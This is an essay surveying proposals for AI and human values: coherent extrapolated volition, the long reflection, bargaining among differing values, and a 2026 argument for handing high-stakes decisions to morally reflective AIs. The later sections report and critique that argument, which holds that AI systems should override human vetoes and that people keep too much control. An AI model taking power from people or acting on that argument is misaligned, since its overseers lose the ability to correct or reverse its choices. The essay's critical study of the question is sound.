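Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is an early proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. Yudkowsky, who worked on making such systems safe, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is roughly what he would choose if he knew better. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict the volitions of everyone alive and act where they agree.

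The prediction would change people in four ways:

| What the AI would suppose | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| People knew more | Fred would ask for box B |
| They thought faster | Someone reaching for a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought |
| They were more like the people they wish they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his wish if he hated less |
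| They had grown up further together | The AI would include people's influence on one another, and would not imagine each of them deciding alone in a padded cell |

The AI would also leave out any desire that a person would not want it to count.

Yudkowsky named three ways such predictions can be poor. "Spread" is when the AI can't tell what someone would want. "Muddle" is when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today.

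Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, not only on how many people share them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gave no formula, but if the larger group's wishes had an average weight of 0.1 and the smaller group's 0.9, the totals would be 6 and 9.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down.

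He meant all of this only as a starting point. The AI's first task would be to find out what process people would want instead, and they might want one without any AI. Two days after writing the essay, he worried that his rules about agreement would make a better process too hard to adopt.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal at length as an example of what he called indirect normativity, in which designers give the AI a way to find out what to value instead of specifying the values themselves. This protects the future from the designers' moral mistakes. But Bostrom pointed out that designers must still decide whose wishes to include, and that the candidates might be people with severe dementia, animals and digital minds as well. Yudkowsky would have started with the people now alive and used their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to include chimpanzees.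 If those wishes included no concern for chimpanzees, chimpanzees would be left out without anyone having represented them in the decision.

Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do what is morally right. If pleasure turned out to be the only good, the AI might have to convert everything, including people, into matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. He suggested limiting the AI to morally permissible actions and having it choose among them based on people's extrapolated wishes.

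Yudkowsky wondered whether someone should review the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. This person, whom he called the Last Judge, could only approve or reject it. But a good future would probably shock anyone living now. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be glad that slavery was gone, but might well recoil from interracial marriage. The judge would block moral progress by rejecting every shocking future, but would have little basis for a decision after learning to distrust their own shock.

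Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other this way. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people predict each other badly and like to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". The daughter's brother therefore shouldn't overrule her by appealing to what she would want on reflection. A superintelligence could predict her better, but that would help only if its makers had also given it the right aim. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the approach only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

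### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed that people should do the reflecting themselves. Humanity would first make the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes very low. It would then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards make irreversible choices such as settling other star systems. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this should take, which start at Ord's "centuries (or more)". The Global Priorities Institute suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, possibly with the help of improved cognitive ability, in its research agenda (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

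MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity then survived for a billion years, the debate would take up 0.001% of its history. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he hoped for many different societies, with fairly free migration between them, so that people could learn from how others live as well as from argument. He also wanted to prevent any one culture from conquering the rest, and to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power.

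Yudkowsky's AI could in principle predict the result of this debate and act on it immediately, without anyone living through the debate. In a long reflection, people would change their minds for reasons they could state, and could object at every step. If a society gradually concluded that machines should look after the old, for example, old people and their children would have argued about it, tried it and perhaps abandoned it several times. They would also have had to live with the mistakes.

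The two proposals assign different roles to advanced AI. In a 2026 online exchange with Wei Dai, Ord explained that he had meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence, and that he thought MacAskill had too. People would use narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems. This is safer in one respect, because nobody has to trust a superintelligence first, but it requires everyone to refrain from building one in the meantime.

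### Could anyone enforce the delay?

The economist Robin Hanson thought that enforcing a long reflection would require a world government. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he observed that many people's small choices often add up within decades to practically irreversible changes. To prevent that for centuries, an authority would need far more intrusive powers than to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

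In the exchange with Dai, Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man. He said that he and MacAskill had never proposed banning all new technology, and wanted to delay only radical steps such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's post, includes a similar reply that people could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as reversal remains possible in principle. Another participant objected that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible in principle. Both have a point, and together they suggest that deciding which changes to forbid would itself be a moral and political choice. For example, people would have to decide whether a treatment that stopped ageing counts as radical. One participant doubted that people who fund research on Alzheimer's disease would accept a ban on living past 120 until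 philosophers had finished their reflection.

Ord's narrower version answers most of Hanson's objection about daily life. It answers less of his objection about power, because a single group that broke the ban on superintelligence could end the reflection for everyone. If the chance of this were only 1% per century, the ban would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of lasting 10,000 years. Governments could try to lower the risk with closer surveillance, but that would bring back the kind of authority Hanson feared.

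It may also be impossible to make humanity safe first and decide about values later. The EA Forum entry reports the objection that safety might require large, irreversible decisions about global government, human enhancement or space. For instance, if settlements around other stars protected humanity from local disasters, people would have to decide whether to found them before the reflection began.

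In 2022, Magnus Vinding criticised the idea that people now should reduce risks and later generations should work out what matters. This division is awkward because people need values to choose which risks to reduce. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most may put much less effort into preventing extinction than someone who mainly wants humanity to have a long future. Defenders can answer that most moral views count extinction as a disaster, so people know enough to begin. That is reasonable for asteroid impacts, which almost nobody wants, but it doesn't show how much freedom people should give up for a little more safety.

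### Would people still think well?

A society that had stopped growing might become worse at reasoning. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that competition keeps people in touch with reality. A tribe with foolish beliefs hunts badly, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. Without such tests, beliefs would spread because they were fun, because they made the believer look good, or because people were afraid to question them. People who could no longer get richer by producing more would also compete over what already existed, and they would use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

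Larks argues that universities, where scholars depend on their peers' opinions, are more vulnerable to such beliefs than businesses. The comparison is partly convincing, but profit is a test of whether people understand customers and machinery, and people can profit from terrible moral views, as slave traders did for centuries. Larks argues more convincingly that practical work trains habits people can then use in ethics, such as following a chain of reasoning and giving up a failed idea.

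MacAskill's plan includes one test that doesn't rely on debate, because people could move to the societies they preferred. Larks replies that a pleasant society may depend on others. For example, a society that had almost no children and relied on immigrants raised elsewhere might attract many people, even though the whole world could not live that way. MacAskill also considered international limits on each country's population, to stop any one country from dominating the others. If the most attractive countries were at their limit, nobody could move there, and migration would reveal little about what people want.

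Larks concludes that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and the settlement of other galaxies. This conclusion fits growth better than settlement, because a society can learn from a failed industrial policy and try another, but it could hardly recall settlers already travelling to another galaxy with values it had since rejected.

Dai is more worried about the people doing the reflecting than about stagnation. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he argues that the name "long reflection" wrongly suggests that people mainly lack time to think. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise it, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments. He also thinks that much of human morality is a status game that punishes careful thought in most places, and that more time alone wouldn't fix any of these problems.

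He finds hope in the fact that humanity has nevertheless made moral progress over thousands of years, for reasons he calls mysterious, so he would preserve the conditions in which it happened. But any planned reflection would change those conditions. If people stopped competing, or consulted AI systems before forming an opinion, nobody could be sure that deliberation would still lead to better views. One reader of Dai's post worried that people would catch fewer of each other's errors if a few AI systems did much of the thinking.

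Another reader thought moral progress was less mysterious and came from changed incentives. Technology had made it easier to behave decently, because a rich person who once relied on slaves can now pay servants, and the media had made cruelty by public figures more visible. If incentives explain most of the progress, it could stop or reverse when they change, however long people reflect.

Ord agreed with much of Dai's diagnosis and saw fixing the problems as part of the long reflection. He pointed out that humanity had improved morally over three thousand years, even though very few people were free to think about ethics. He would not give the process a formal structure, and he expected any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. That may be true of a bad institution or a dull consensus, but it is less reassuring about persuasion, since an AI system has already beaten elite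 debaters at it. Ord's ban on superintelligence would keep out the most dangerous AI persuaders, but not existing ones.

They also disagree about the order of events. Ord would deal with the current emergencies before starting the reflection. Dai expects humanity to be secure only once it has largely corrected itself, because until then people might lock in a mistake or end the reflection early out of overconfidence.

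### Agreement, and what bargaining can do without it

Both Yudkowsky's proposal and the long reflection become much easier if people's values grow more alike as they reflect. To argue that even enemies could accept the same procedure, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda members who were about to build a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions and to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and they could give him the same advice. They might accept because they expected everyone to embrace Islam after enough reflection, and he might accept because he expected a different result. But at least one side would be wrong, and it might withdraw its support as soon as it saw the result.

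In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith gave a reason to expect large disagreements. Yudkowsky had long warned that if an AI were powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted, and its values differed slightly from human ones, it could create a world humans would find worthless. Carlsmith asked why the same would not be true of two humans. Their values may look alike only because neither can reshape the world very much.

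Population ethics shows how this could happen. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some level, so each life contributes its welfare minus that level. Here are two invented worlds, with the critical level set at 5:

| World | Value under totalism | Value under a critical-level theory |
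|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion people with welfare 1 | 1,000 billion | −4,000 billion |
| 5 billion people with welfare 100 | 500 billion | 475 billion |

A totalist would choose the first world, but the other theorist would think it worse than an empty world. The two could still have voted the same way all their lives, because nobody today can create a trillion people.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered what people could achieve by bargaining if they didn't converge. People who care about different things can trade. Suppose two groups have equal power. The first cares mostly about what happens near Earth, while the second values resources equally wherever they are, and nearly all of them are far away. With each group's best outcome set at 100, the scores might be:

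| Arrangement | Group that cares about Earth | Group that cares about the whole universe |
|---|---|---|
| Each controls half of everything | 50 | 50 |
| The first controls the region near Earth, the second controls the rest | 90 | 99 |

Neither group has changed its values, and both get most of what they want. Bostrom had suggested something similar for a universe devoted to pleasure, in which people could keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies.

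Such a trade works only if each group is fairly indifferent to what the other does with its share. If the second group planned to fill distant galaxies with barely happy people, the first might be so horrified that no amount of control over Earth would make up for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worried about threats, since someone could gain bargaining power by preparing to create whatever the others most detested. Bargaining also reflects the values of those who have something to bargain with, so if the best moral view were held by people without power, or by nobody yet, trade alone would not put it into practice.

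### Handing the decisions to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the bolder proposal that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that their values should change when they meet good moral arguments. The author, a utilitarian who writes under a pseudonym, was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought when its newsletter, *ForeWord*, published the piece in June 2026.

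The essay gives three main reasons for handing decisions to AI at all. Developers can aim directly for virtue when they build an AI, whereas humans evolved without anyone aiming for it. A superintelligence would also better understand complicated problems, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. And when technology changes very quickly, some decisions may be needed faster than people can make them.

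The reason for choosing AIs that reflect is that humanity is probably still making moral mistakes. Nearly all earlier societies accepted some practice, such as torture or slavery, that now seems monstrous. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people today are making such a mistake about the suffering of wild animals, and fears that they will neglect digital minds if those minds turn out to be conscious. An AI that fixed today's values in place would preserve such errors.

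The essay gives rough guesses of what is at stake. If moral truths exist, reflective AIs might create a world close to the best possible. If not, they might follow a compromise between the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity became totalists, totalism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise world would have less than 10% of the best world's value, and that a future nobody steers by moral values would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value, or less than 1% of the best world's. The argument relies heavily on these guesses, which depend on disputed views about how much value lies in creating new happy minds.

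The compromise is close to Yudkowsky's proposal and requires the same decisions about which kind of reflection is ideal and whose reflection counts. The AIs would also have to decide whether moral truths exist, and so whether people's values should have any influence.

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand over power until the AIs met several conditions:

- There is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims.
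- They are excellent at philosophy and willing to change their minds.
- They don't want to fix their present values permanently.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question.
- They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and have then advised people on larger decisions.

Governments could also require leading models from different companies to agree on a plan, and keep a legal way to take power back if the handover happened too early. The models' agreement would be weak evidence that the plan was good if they shared the same faults.

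### Why not just take the advice?

People could instead keep the final decision and consult the AIs. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would ignore the advice when it mattered most, and compares giving them a veto over a wiser system to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it, and people would probably ignore an AI that told them to spend vast resources on wild animals.

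The comparison leaves out that the rules of chess settle who has won. If Carlsen's strange sacrifice leads to checkmate, the beginner can see that it was right. Nobody could check in this way whether it was right to give a galaxy to wild animals. A chess mistake also loses only one game. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of its disagreements with people about a permanent change, and that following it gains 1 unit when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. Following it would lose 1.1 units on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20).

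Bentham's Bulldog can fairly reply that human control has permanent risks too, since people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. The conclusion would change if refusing the AI's advice could be as disastrous as following it. But where people can refuse now and accept later, waiting loses much less than a permanent mistake would.

Many people would object to a handover even if the decisions were good, because it would leave them with little say over their own future. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already hand power to elected representatives, and that digital minds may one day vastly outnumber humans, so denying them a vote would exclude far more beings. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and a company might be able to create a million digital voters in an afternoon and choose their opinions. The essay proposes tight limits on who may create AIs, but somebody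 would have to set them before the new voters could change them. Societies can also protect beings without giving them political power. Laws protect children, for example, and Bentham's Bulldog notes that few people object to denying children the vote.

People might also dislike what the AIs conclude. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change enormously over long periods anyway, unless someone locks them in, and that parents already leave the world to children who will disagree with them. This weakens the objection, but generations overlap, so parents can argue with their children for decades and teach them much of what they value. A change that took AIs a week might leave no time for anyone to object.

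### Who decides that a change was an improvement?

Suppose an AI begins by caring about human freedom and later concludes, after much moral argument, that freedom matters much less than happiness. It might have seen something people missed, or it might have been misled by a clever but mistaken argument. Once people have good evidence of the AI's philosophical ability, Bentham's Bulldog would ask it whether its conclusion is objectively right, but the difficulty then is getting that evidence.

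The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers and building tests of philosophical skill. Philosophers can recognise a valid argument or a new distinction, and an AI that found errors in their published work would earn some trust. But philosophers disagree about the largest moral questions, so they have no agreed answers to grade an AI's answers against. An AI that shared their opinions would show only that it had learned them. If it defended a conclusion they rejected, they might change their minds only because it was persuasive. The AI's approval of its own new values would also prove little.

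A partial solution is to judge the steps in the AI's reasoning without relying on its conclusion. If the AI stopped valuing freedom because it had learned that people are miserable when they have many choices, others could examine the evidence. If it had found that two of its principles conflicted, they could check the conflict and consider whether it had given up the right one. People could also ask several independent systems to look for flaws in the argument, and wait some years before the change took effect. Human judges would still make mistakes, but critics could point these out, and nobody would need to trust the AI's new values to assess them.

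This would slow the AIs down, which weakens the case for handing them decisions that must be made quickly. It would also rule out changes that no human could follow. Bentham's Bulldog would regard that as a serious loss, since the most important moral truths may be among the strangest. But when nobody can follow a change, people can't tell whether it is a moral discovery or an error, and they would have to decide whether to accept it without knowing.
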